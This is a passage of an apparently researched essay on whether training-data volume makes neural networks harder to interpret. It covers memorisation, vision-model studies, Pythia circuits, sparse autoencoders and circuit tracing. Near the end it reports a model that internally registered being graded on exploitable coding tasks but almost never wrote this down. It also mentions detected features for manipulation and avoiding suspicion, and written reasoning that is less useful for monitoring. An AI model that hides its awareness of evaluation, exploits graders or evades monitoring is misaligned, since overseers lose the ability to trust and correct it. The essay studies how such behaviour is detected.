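A blanket rule against repetition would still be wrong. *Emergent properties with repeated examples* (2024) cites earlier work which found that going through a whole data set up to four times is almost as good as having new data. In its own experiments, repetition helped networks learn some arithmetic tasks, including one that they did not learn otherwise. *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) also found that repeating a smaller set can save computation on such tasks, and *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repetition helps when developers fine-tune models on long worked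 solutions. These gains in speed or ability don't show that the resulting models are easier to understand.

### Whether a memorising network is easy to read

A defender of small data could reply that memorising makes a network easier to explain. The toy network trained on five examples can be described completely by saying that it places each example at one of five corners. Henighan and colleagues found that such networks look messy to someone searching for features but simple to someone plotting the training examples. Explaining a network this way requires access to the training set, which a small, public set would provide. A nearest-neighbour model can also be explained by its training examples.

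This argument works well only for networks that do little more than store a few distinct examples. In the simplest toy networks, people can read the stored examples directly from the parameters, but this becomes much harder once the examples overlap, even in tiny networks. The raters could make little sense of most features in the CoinRun networks, which had only 100 levels to memorise.

*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, reviews experiments on text that language models reproduce word for word. Memorising a text took substantial repetition, and researchers could not attribute the memorisation to specific parameters alone, because it also relied on the model's general ability with language. Researchers can therefore know that a model has memorised a passage without knowing where or how it stores it.

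A description of the stored examples also does not explain the network's output for a new input, which is what people most often want explained. A network that has memorised 1,000 loan applications will still score the next applicant. The list of applications does not explain her score unless someone also knows how the network compares her with the earlier applicants, and a network, unlike a nearest-neighbour model, has no stated rule for that comparison.

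### From toy networks to larger models

The toy network stores everything in two numbers, and modular addition has one exact rule. Real text mixes facts that a model can only memorise with patterns that it can generalise, and this mixture can change what the model learns. When Huang and colleagues trained networks on modular addition together with a task that required pure memorisation, a network had to be about 1,570 times larger than for addition alone before it learned to do new sums.

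Some of the pattern does appear in larger models. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of language models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. On random strings, which contain nothing general to learn, the models could store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. On real text, they memorised until they reached their capacity. As the data grew beyond that, they kept less information about individual texts and learned more about general patterns. Double descent began when the data exceeded the model's capacity.

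By a rough calculation, a network that is small by current standards could memorise a training set that a person could read. A model about as good as Chinchilla, with a loss of about 2, fails to predict about 2.8 bits of information in each token. A set of 133 million tokens, or about three years' reading, therefore contains around 380 million bits that a model would have to memorise, and a network with about 105 million parameters could hold them all. With 15 trillion tokens and 8 billion parameters, the data exceed the model's capacity about 1,500 times, so it can memorise only a tiny fraction of them.

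*Memorization to Generalization* (2025) describes a similar transition in diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. The researchers trained a separate model for each size of training set and kept the configuration the same. As the sets grew, the models went from copying training images to producing new ones, with an intermediate stage.

These studies measure memorisation, and a model that has stopped memorising may still be hard to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests interpretability more directly, using language models that researchers train to have an unusual behaviour so that others can practise finding it. Generating the training data differently made the behaviour substantially easier or harder to find, even when the behaviour, its strength and the training method stayed the same. Mixing the examples that teach the behaviour into a model's broader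 fine-tuning data seemed to make it harder to find than adding them afterwards, although one search method gave the opposite result in one case.

This complicates the diversity hypothesis. Varied data may help a network form clear features for things that recur throughout the data, such as the saws in CoinRun, but make it harder to notice what the network learned from only a small part of it. The comparison of different data covered only a few models because training more would have cost too much. It shows that the choice of data can affect how readable a network is, but not which kinds of data are best.

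## Interpretability compared across real models

In the toy networks and in CoinRun, more data eventually made networks easier to interpret. Comparisons of full-size models have found neither the same benefit nor clear harm. Most of them changed something else along with the data, such as the length of training or the training objective (the task a model is scored on during training).

### A test with nine vision models

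In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) asked people to interpret parts of nine image-recognition models. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old and had 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Most were trained only on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. For two of the designs, the team also tested a version trained on 400 million captioned images from LAION.

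The team picked 767 units at random. A unit is a single neuron, or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. The participant then saw two new images, one of each kind, and had to pick the one that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time. For example, if the strongly activating images all showed feathers and the weakly activating ones showed cars, a participant would choose a duck over a lorry.

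More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the team's attention checks. Thirty people judged each unit. The team had decided in advance that a difference between two models would matter in practice only if it was at least ten percentage points.

With real photographs as examples, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Neither more parameters nor 400 times as many training images made a practically relevant difference, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Synthetic examples, which software generates to activate a unit as strongly as possible, helped participants less than photographs did for every model the team tested with them.

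The 80% came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were among the most extreme in ImageNet. The team made the task harder for two models of the same design, one trained on each data set. They first took the strong image from the 99th percentile, so only 1% of ImageNet, roughly 13,000 images, activated the unit more. Scores dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, and fell close to the 50% expected from guessing when they were synthetic. Scores fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles, which the team tried only with photographs. The participants had evidently learned what activates a unit most strongly, but not how it responds to the majority of images.

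Training data might affect interpretability in a way that doesn't show up in the averages. In the two models trained on 400 million images, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than early ones, while the pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on a large data set may make later layers more interpretable and early ones less so.

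### Why the vision test cannot isolate data volume

The ImageNet versions learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, while the LAION versions, which were CLIP models, learned to match images with captions. Equal scores therefore don't show that data volume has no effect, since more data could have made units clearer while caption matching made them less clear.

Single units are also a poor measure of interpretability when a network stores features in superposition. A network could have clear features that are each spread over many units, and it would still score as hard to read on the test. Superposition might also explain why results on the harder task were so poor. If a unit responds strongly to one feature and weakly to another, as in the pentagon of five features, the images that activate it most would show only the first, while images further down the ranking would include the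 second. The team found that the less extreme images did not form a separate cluster of activations, but overlapping features need not form separate clusters.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a further problem with the two-choice format in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They reran the task for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for the other, apparently by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. In the original study, participants had scored 83% and 80% on these models. The first model is therefore 23 points above its new baseline and the second 27, which reverses their order.

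### Later studies of vision models

Colin and colleagues then designed a test in which participants could not reach the answer by ruling out a second image. They used sparse autoencoders to separate mixed features, showed participants where each feature was active in nine images, and asked them to click where it would be active in a new one. Other participants described the feature in words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

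All six models were vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images, and the other four were general-purpose models, which developers usually train on much larger collections. On a scale where a click on an average part of the image scores 50, the four general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80, while the labelled-image model of the same size scored 86. The descriptions gave a broadly similar ranking.

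This is better evidence that newer models can be harder to interpret, because it doesn't depend on single neurons. But it doesn't show that data volume is the reason, since the models also had different objectives. Features confined to a small part of the image were easier to interpret, and DINOv3, a general-purpose model whose objective encourages such features, scored 79.6, compared with 71 for its predecessor, DINOv2. Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though it was among the least interpretable models, so people's impressions of how well they understand a model are unreliable.

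*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants in the two-choice task with software that estimates how similar two images look to people. The software's average scores for the models in the first study had a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores. The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. Colin and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy and interpretability, but with only six models they could easily have missed one. Their estimated correlations for image classification were between −0.48 and −0.60, similar to the result from 835 models.

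The team also used the automated test to score one network after each of 100 training passes through ImageNet. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while the network's accuracy improved. The team tentatively suggests that a network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

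The network saw the same images on every pass, so the decline in interpretability came with longer training, not a larger training set. Critics of large-scale training could still cite it as a case of a network becoming harder to read as it learned more. The automated score is also based on single units, so it has the same weakness as the human test when features are mixed.

### The same circuits after more training

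Language models are better for studying the effect of the amount of training data, because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. A later checkpoint has the same architecture and objective as an earlier one but has been trained on more text. Pythia is a family of open language models of many sizes, all trained on the same data, with 154 checkpoints for each size.

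In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched these checkpoints, from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, for the circuits that perform four simple tasks. In one task, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with at least 80% of the full model's performance.

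The circuit for the names works in three stages, each carried out by attention components, or heads:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. A second group uses this signal to steer later heads away from "John".
3. The last group copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the end of the sentence, while other heads lower the score of the repeated name.

The heads that copy names appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, at about the same point in models of different sizes. Training continued to 300 billion tokens, at least 37 times as much text, and the models kept using the same three-stage method. Tigges and colleagues tested this by disrupting each stage and measuring how much worse the model did. The heads in the last stage accounted for more than 70% of the effect at the checkpoints they tested.

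The individual heads were less stable. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads compensated and the model's performance held up. An explanation that lists particular heads may therefore become outdated if a developer continues training the model, even when a description of the method remains correct.

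Larger models used broadly the same method but had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across the four tasks, although each figure is based on only six model sizes. During training, circuit size sometimes stayed the same and sometimes fluctuated a lot, with no clear pattern. On these tasks, the number of parts to explain therefore increased more consistently with extra parameters than with extra training text.

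The tasks were easy enough for even small models to learn, and nearly all the models ended up equally good at them. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways, would show different trends.

### Features followed through pretraining

Other researchers have followed features through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. One method is to train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and match up their features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains that this matching is error-prone because autoencoders that start from different random numbers learn partly different features. A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints, with a separate strength for each feature at each checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses these strengths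 to distinguish features found at only one checkpoint from those shared by several.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Early in training, the models mainly learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Most of the features that training produced began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. The team measured how long features last in the smaller model and found that most were present in over 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that appears at step 1,000 can be present in at most 66%, so most lasted almost to the end of training.

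Features that peaked later tended to be more complex. An AI model rated the complexity of 100 features on a scale from 1, for a single word, to 5, for a theme that unites many contexts. The correlation between complexity and the time of the peak was 0.309, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. More complex features may take longer to describe but still be readable, and an investigator may learn more from a feature for a theme than from one for a single word.

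Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) reported a much larger change in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint of the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, labelled its features with concepts such as "Newton's Laws Applications", and looked for the same features in earlier checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were by the end. Across the final models, the share of active concepts rose from under 5% at 160 million parameters to about 95% at 410 million.

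These figures don't show that early or small models are unreadable. Ge and colleagues found that most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000 and kept turning slowly afterwards. A tool fitted to the final checkpoint could therefore miss a feature that was present earlier but pointed in a different direction. Sawmya and colleagues rotated each smaller model's internal values to line up with those of the largest before comparing model sizes, which could introduce similar errors.

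Scoring the features more carefully would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored features in Pythia models and in copies with random parameters. Much as Korznikov and colleagues did for neurons, they tested whether an AI model's description of a feature predicts where it is active. The trained models and random copies often had similar scores, although the random copies had learned nothing. Scores also rose with model size in the random copies, so a higher score for a larger model does not show that it learned clearer features. However, features in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range.

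### Neurons in larger models and in models trained on simple text

Studies of single neurons suggest that model size affects how selectively neurons respond, but not in the same way for every neuron. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) tested 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in each of six language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and found that neurons in larger models were less specific to one feature. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) separates "Rosetta neurons", which have counterparts in other models, from the rest and tests whether the Rosetta neurons become relatively more selective as models grow. According to the same paper, whether a neuron seems to respond to one thing depends on the inputs, the test and how finely the researchers divide up meanings. For example, a neuron that responds to animals has one meaning if researchers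 treat "animals" as a single category, but several if they separate dogs from fish.

The most useful finding for accountability would be that small models trained on simple text are easier to interpret. *TinyStories* (2023) introduced a collection of short stories that two larger language models wrote using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters trained on these stories could write fluent ones several paragraphs long. The paper also claimed that neurons in such models are easier to interpret than those in larger ones.

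The claim is plausible, but the effect of the text can't be separated from the effect of model size, because both differ from those of an ordinary language model. A training set of simple text also isn't necessarily small, since a developer could generate a trillion tokens of children's stories. Simple stories do not guarantee readable neurons either. Korznikov and colleagues' dense models were also trained on children's stories, and descriptions of their neurons did only modestly better than guesswork.

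### The missing comparison

The table shows why these studies leave the effect of data volume unsettled.

| Study | What varied | What stayed the same | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine vision models | Images, objective, model size and design | Design, in the comparison of data sets | Scaling up brought no large gain for single units |
| Colin and colleagues | Objective and training data | Model size, in the main comparison | General-purpose models can be harder to read |
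| Zimmermann and colleagues, one network during training | Passes through the same images | Architecture, objective and images | Longer training can make units harder to read |
| Tigges and colleagues | Tokens read and model size | Training data and model family | Methods for simple tasks can survive much more training |
| Ge and colleagues | Tokens read | Architecture and objective, within each model | When features form and how long they last |
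| *TinyStories* | Kind of text and model size | Neither | Small models can learn to write simple stories |

No study seems to have trained the same architecture with the same objective on a series of training sets, each containing all the smaller ones, and then scored the finished models' interpretability with current methods. The Pythia checkpoints come closest, since an early checkpoint was trained on only part of the text used for a later one. But developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters as training goes on, so an early checkpoint is an unfinished model and may differ from one trained to completion on less text.

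A direct test could use training sets of 1 billion, 10 billion, 100 billion and 1 trillion tokens. If each model trained on its set once, those with less data would also get fewer training steps. If all of them trained for the same number of steps, those with less data would repeat the same text, which can damage general mechanisms such as induction heads. Researchers would need to run both versions to separate these effects. They would also need to score untrained copies of each model to check that the scores reflect what the models learned.

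Training both versions, with a billion parameters per model, would take about 2.5 × 10^22 operations, around 4% of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022.

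## What can be read from inside models trained on trillions of tokens

Researchers can explain some answers of large language models in terms that people can follow, without reading the training set. They use a sparse autoencoder to split a model's internal activity into features, or a related tool that also links the features into a circuit. They have found a good deal that is intelligible this way, so a huge training set doesn't make a model unknowable. But they also miss a lot, and some of what they miss depends on the training data.

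### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Because of superposition, a feature usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons' values, and researchers have to find these directions. They first run the model on a large amount of text and record its activity at one layer as a list of numbers, x, for every token. The autoencoder then calculates a strength for each feature i:

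fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The product eᵢ · x is large when x points the same way as eᵢ. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most features are inactive on any given token. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activity by multiplying each feature's direction, dᵢ, by its strength and adding up the results:

x′ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts e, c, d and b to minimise the average over all tokens of

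loss = |x − x′|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Without the factor |dᵢ|, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

Suppose only the first feature is present in the toy network that stores five features in a pentagon, so the two stored numbers are 1 and 0. An autoencoder could rebuild them exactly from the first direction at strength 1, or from the second and fifth directions at strength 1.62 each, because the sideways parts of those two cancel. The penalty is λ for using one direction and 3.24λ for using two, so training favours the explanation with one feature, which is correct here.

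The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of features. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the estimated strength and λ is the weight of the penalty. This loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. A more basic problem is that nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare with the autoencoder's. Researchers choose how many features to allow and how much sparsity to require, and a low loss does not prove that they chose well.

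### Naming features and testing the names

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) was the first large demonstration on a commercial model. The team trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

An autoencoder's features come without names, so researchers name them by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly, or by having an AI model read the passages and propose a description. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the activating text matched the name, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match).

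Naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that when the bridge feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Participants in the study of nine vision models also had trouble with less extreme images.

Researchers therefore also change a feature's strength and watch what the model does. In one test, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have forgotten it, though a model of this kind cannot do that. A feature for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When they set that feature to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. They set another feature to ten times its maximum to make the model write a scam e-mail. These tests show that a feature can change behaviour, but they are weaker evidence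 about what it does at its normal strength.

### Tracing one answer through a model

Features from a single layer do not reveal how a model reached its answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method for linking features across layers. They applied it to a small model with 18 layers and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The method has five steps:

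1. The researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the output of the model's neurons in every layer from features that are rarely active. The objective is again reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. Each feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. For one prompt, they replace the neurons with these features and add whatever the features fail to reproduce as a fixed correction, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, which determine the tokens that the model draws information from.
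3. With these things fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. An earlier feature contributes its strength multiplied by the weight of its connection to the later one, so the researchers can calculate which features activated which.
4. They discard the features and connections that matter least to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. They then group features with related meanings by hand.
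5. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the later features and the answer change as expected.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

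The researchers found evidence of both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated others that make the model name a capital. Together these led to "Austin". The model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

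The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because the two-step explanation predicts a specific new answer that a memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce. The two steps also resemble what Wang and colleagues found in small networks trained on invented facts about people. The researchers illustrated their features with passages from public data sets, so explaining this answer did not require access to Claude's own training set. The explanation reduced inference-opacity for one prompt but not training-opacity, since it did not identify the documents from which the model learned that Dallas is in Texas.

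### How much the tools miss

The next table gives the results for the largest autoencoder or transcoder trained on each model. The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the autoencoder rebuilt the activity at one layer, while the transcoders predicted the output of neurons in nearly every layer.

| Model | Features | Average active per token | Activity left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
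| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 34 million | Under 300 | Up to 35% |
| 18-layer model (2025) | 10 million | 88 | About 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million in use.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in these, tracing captures only a small part of what the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's neurons with features and left out the corrections, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's for half of a set of moderately hard prompts.

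Some failures result from holding the attention patterns fixed. When asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B. In the trace, this choice came from a feature that marks text following "B", which does not explain how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. In another case, the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with odd capitals and misspellings. Nearly everything in the trace was unexplained error, so they could not tell why the model refused.

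Researchers also misread the features they do find. Ameisen and colleagues discovered that they had mislabelled several features involved in two-digit addition, where they could test each feature on every possible input. They had labelled one "the sum ends in 5", but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Such mistakes would be harder to catch in subjects such as law or medicine, where researchers can't test every possible input.

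The transcoder can produce the same activity as the model by a different method, so an accurate description of the transcoder may still be wrong about the model. When the researchers switched off individual features, the effects on later features correlated at 0.72 with the influence they had calculated. The predictions were much less accurate for features many layers later.

### Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

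The range of a model's training data affects how much of the model these tools can capture. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary (an autoencoder's set of features). They then checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The more often a concept's name appeared in text like the autoencoder's training data, the more likely the dictionary was to contain a feature for it.

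They also found a rule for how large a dictionary has to be. A concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared roughly once in every N tokens, where N is the number of features in use. With 12 million features in use, that means once in 12 million tokens, or 1.25 million times in a training set of 15 trillion tokens. A concept could therefore appear hundreds of thousands of times in training and still have no feature in the dictionary.

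Capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion features in use, or 83 times as many. The computation needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of text. If the text has to grow along with the features, so that each feature still appears often enough to learn, the computation grows by a factor of 83 squared, or nearly 7,000. Templeton and colleagues concluded that finding all the features in every layer would take far more computation than it took to train Claude, and that researchers would need more efficient methods.

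A larger training set can make this problem worse. Suppose a model learns a name after it appears 1,000 times in the training data. With 10 billion training tokens, the rarest names it learns appear once in 10 million tokens, so by the rule a dictionary needs about 10 million features to include them. With 10 trillion tokens, the rarest names appear once in 10 billion tokens, and the dictionary needs about 10 billion features. If the model has the capacity to learn the extra names, researchers have a thousand times as many features to find.

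But the variety of the text creates this work, and a thousand more copies of the same documents would add no new names. A network of a given size can also store only so much, so more text cannot keep adding concepts forever. When a concept has no feature of its own, several features together may still identify it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State.

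The rule may also reflect the autoencoder's training data more than the model's. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which mattered, because the two had a very similar mix of text. An experiment with artificial data suggests that the autoencoder's data matter a great deal. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activity from 3,200 known features packed into 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time and some far more common than others. Four leading autoencoder designs each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

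That experiment did not use a language model, so the rare features that the autoencoders missed were known to be there. The autoencoders' design also affected how many features they recovered. When all the features were equally common, the best design recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none. An investigator interested in a rare subject might therefore get better results without changing the model, by using a different autoencoder design or training the autoencoder on more text about that subject.

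Larger dictionaries also give people more features to read. At one minute per feature, a full-time reader would need about 100 years to read 12 million. Many would be narrow variants of the same idea. For example, the single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to 11 in the largest. Explaining one answer is easier, because only a few hundred features are active on each token.

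### Tests with random parameters

A tool for finding out what a model has learned should give very different results for a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia models with copies that had random weights, and the scores for automated descriptions of features often did not differ much. However, the researchers ran ordinary text through the random copies and trained each autoencoder on the resulting activity for 100 million tokens.

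They also ran a control in which a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token. The descriptions then did little better than guessing. One explanation they consider is that language already has the structure autoencoders detect, since any particular word is absent from most passages. A random network might preserve enough of this pattern for an autoencoder to recover it. If so, some of the features researchers find in a trained model reflect the text they fed in rather than what the model learned.

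The smallest Pythia models were an exception, as their random copies scored noticeably lower than the originals. Earlier researchers had also found clear differences between trained and random networks, in single-layer language models and in models trained on chess games.

Korznikov and colleagues used a different control on real language models, comparing ordinary autoencoders with versions that kept some components at or near their random starting values. The constrained versions scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On a test of whether researchers could use the features to edit specific facts, the constrained versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

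One of the constraints was fairly loose, though. Each feature's direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, where 1 means identical. It could still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to the start, which left considerable room for learning. Even so, good scores on the standard tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the units a model uses.

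These objections weaken the Dallas example less than they weaken an average score. A network with random parameters would answer "Austin" only by chance, and the researchers changed the model's answer to the one their explanation predicted. They may have divided the model's activity into somewhat arbitrary pieces, but they did find something in the model that represents the state and affects the answer.

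### Disappointing results on practical tasks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with the practical task of detecting users who want a model to help them do harm. They compared the autoencoders' features with a linear probe, which computes one weighted sum of the model's internal values, using weights learned from labelled examples. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and ran the main test on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless ones that looked harmful.

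The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them well but did distinctly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap, another sign that the tool's own training data matter. A linear probe also did worse on activity that the autoencoder had rebuilt, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

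Smith and colleagues decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods could match autoencoders at tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. The autoencoders' features did help Smith and colleagues discover that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket, which they corrected before the final comparison.

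The interpretability researcher Sam Marks replied that the probing test did not measure what the team thought. Marks argued that even an autoencoder that split a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not yield a better detector, because a detector doesn't necessarily benefit from using only a few concepts. A member of the team answered that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one implied the autoencoder had not found the right concepts. The team had also based its decision on several other failed applications and on known faults of the method.

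Marks also pointed out that a linear probe is not an interpretability method if people use it only to sort prompts. This matters more to the question of opacity than the size of the gap does. A bank could use a very accurate probe to detect fraudulent applications and still be unable to tell an applicant why the probe flagged hers. The DeepMind results are good evidence against relying on autoencoders for detection, but weaker evidence on whether autoencoders help people explain a model.

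The disagreement was partly about how complete an explanation has to be. Marks thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and partial understanding should already be useful. He conceded that researchers who had hoped for an accurate account of everything in a model had more reason to be disappointed.

### How laboratories use the tools in 2026

The leading laboratories have since shifted towards seeking partial understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within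 about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that does not appear in a model's written reasoning and investigating incidents after they happen.

Anthropic already uses autoencoders to assess new models before or around their release. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, includes a broad assessment of whether the model behaves as intended. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, the company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and calculated which features most influenced its behaviour. Researchers gave these features names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

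Such tools can reveal things that a model's written output does not. Digital Applied (2026), in a guide to the system card for the later models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes coding tasks used in training where a model could exploit the grading. In about 24% of these episodes, the model's internal activity indicated that it was aware of being graded, but it almost never wrote this down. The figure depends on researchers having interpreted the activity correctly, and the tests with random parameters call such interpretations into question.

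People may need these methods for looking inside models more often as they can learn less from the reasoning that models write out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's.

Outsiders can trace how a model produces its answers only if its parameters are public. Anthropic released software that lets anyone do this for several such models, but not for its own commercial models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Whether outsiders can inspect a leading model therefore depends first on whether its developer keeps the parameters secret.

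### Unexplained is not the same as unknowable

If "unknowable" means that nobody can explain any of a model's answers, the Dallas example refutes the claim. The weaker claim, that nobody can explain a large language model completely, is true of all of them today, but the volume of training data is only one of several possible reasons.

Researchers could not trace the question about the Second World War because their method does not explain attention, and the same gap would exist for a model trained on much less text. ARC's researchers also could not fully explain the 432-parameter network, even though it had no rare concepts to miss. The shortage of features for rare concepts, however, gets worse as a model learns about more things.

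Training on broad data may also make some explanations more general. Lindsey and colleagues found that features which work across languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. If one circuit handles the same question in English, French and Chinese, researchers have one mechanism to understand instead of three. However, the two models differed in size and probably in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

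Whether a researcher can explain why a model treated a particular person as it did is so far a matter of luck. The researcher might find a convincing explanation, as with the Dallas prompt, or mostly unexplained error. An agency that has to justify every decision could not depend on a method that satisfactorily explains about one prompt in four.

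## Tracing an output back to training examples

Interpretability tools showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, identifies the state as Texas before answering Austin. They did not show which training documents the model used to learn that Dallas is in Texas. Data attribution estimates which training examples influenced an output, and by how much. A larger training set complicates this because each additional document is another possible cause.

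### Retraining without one example

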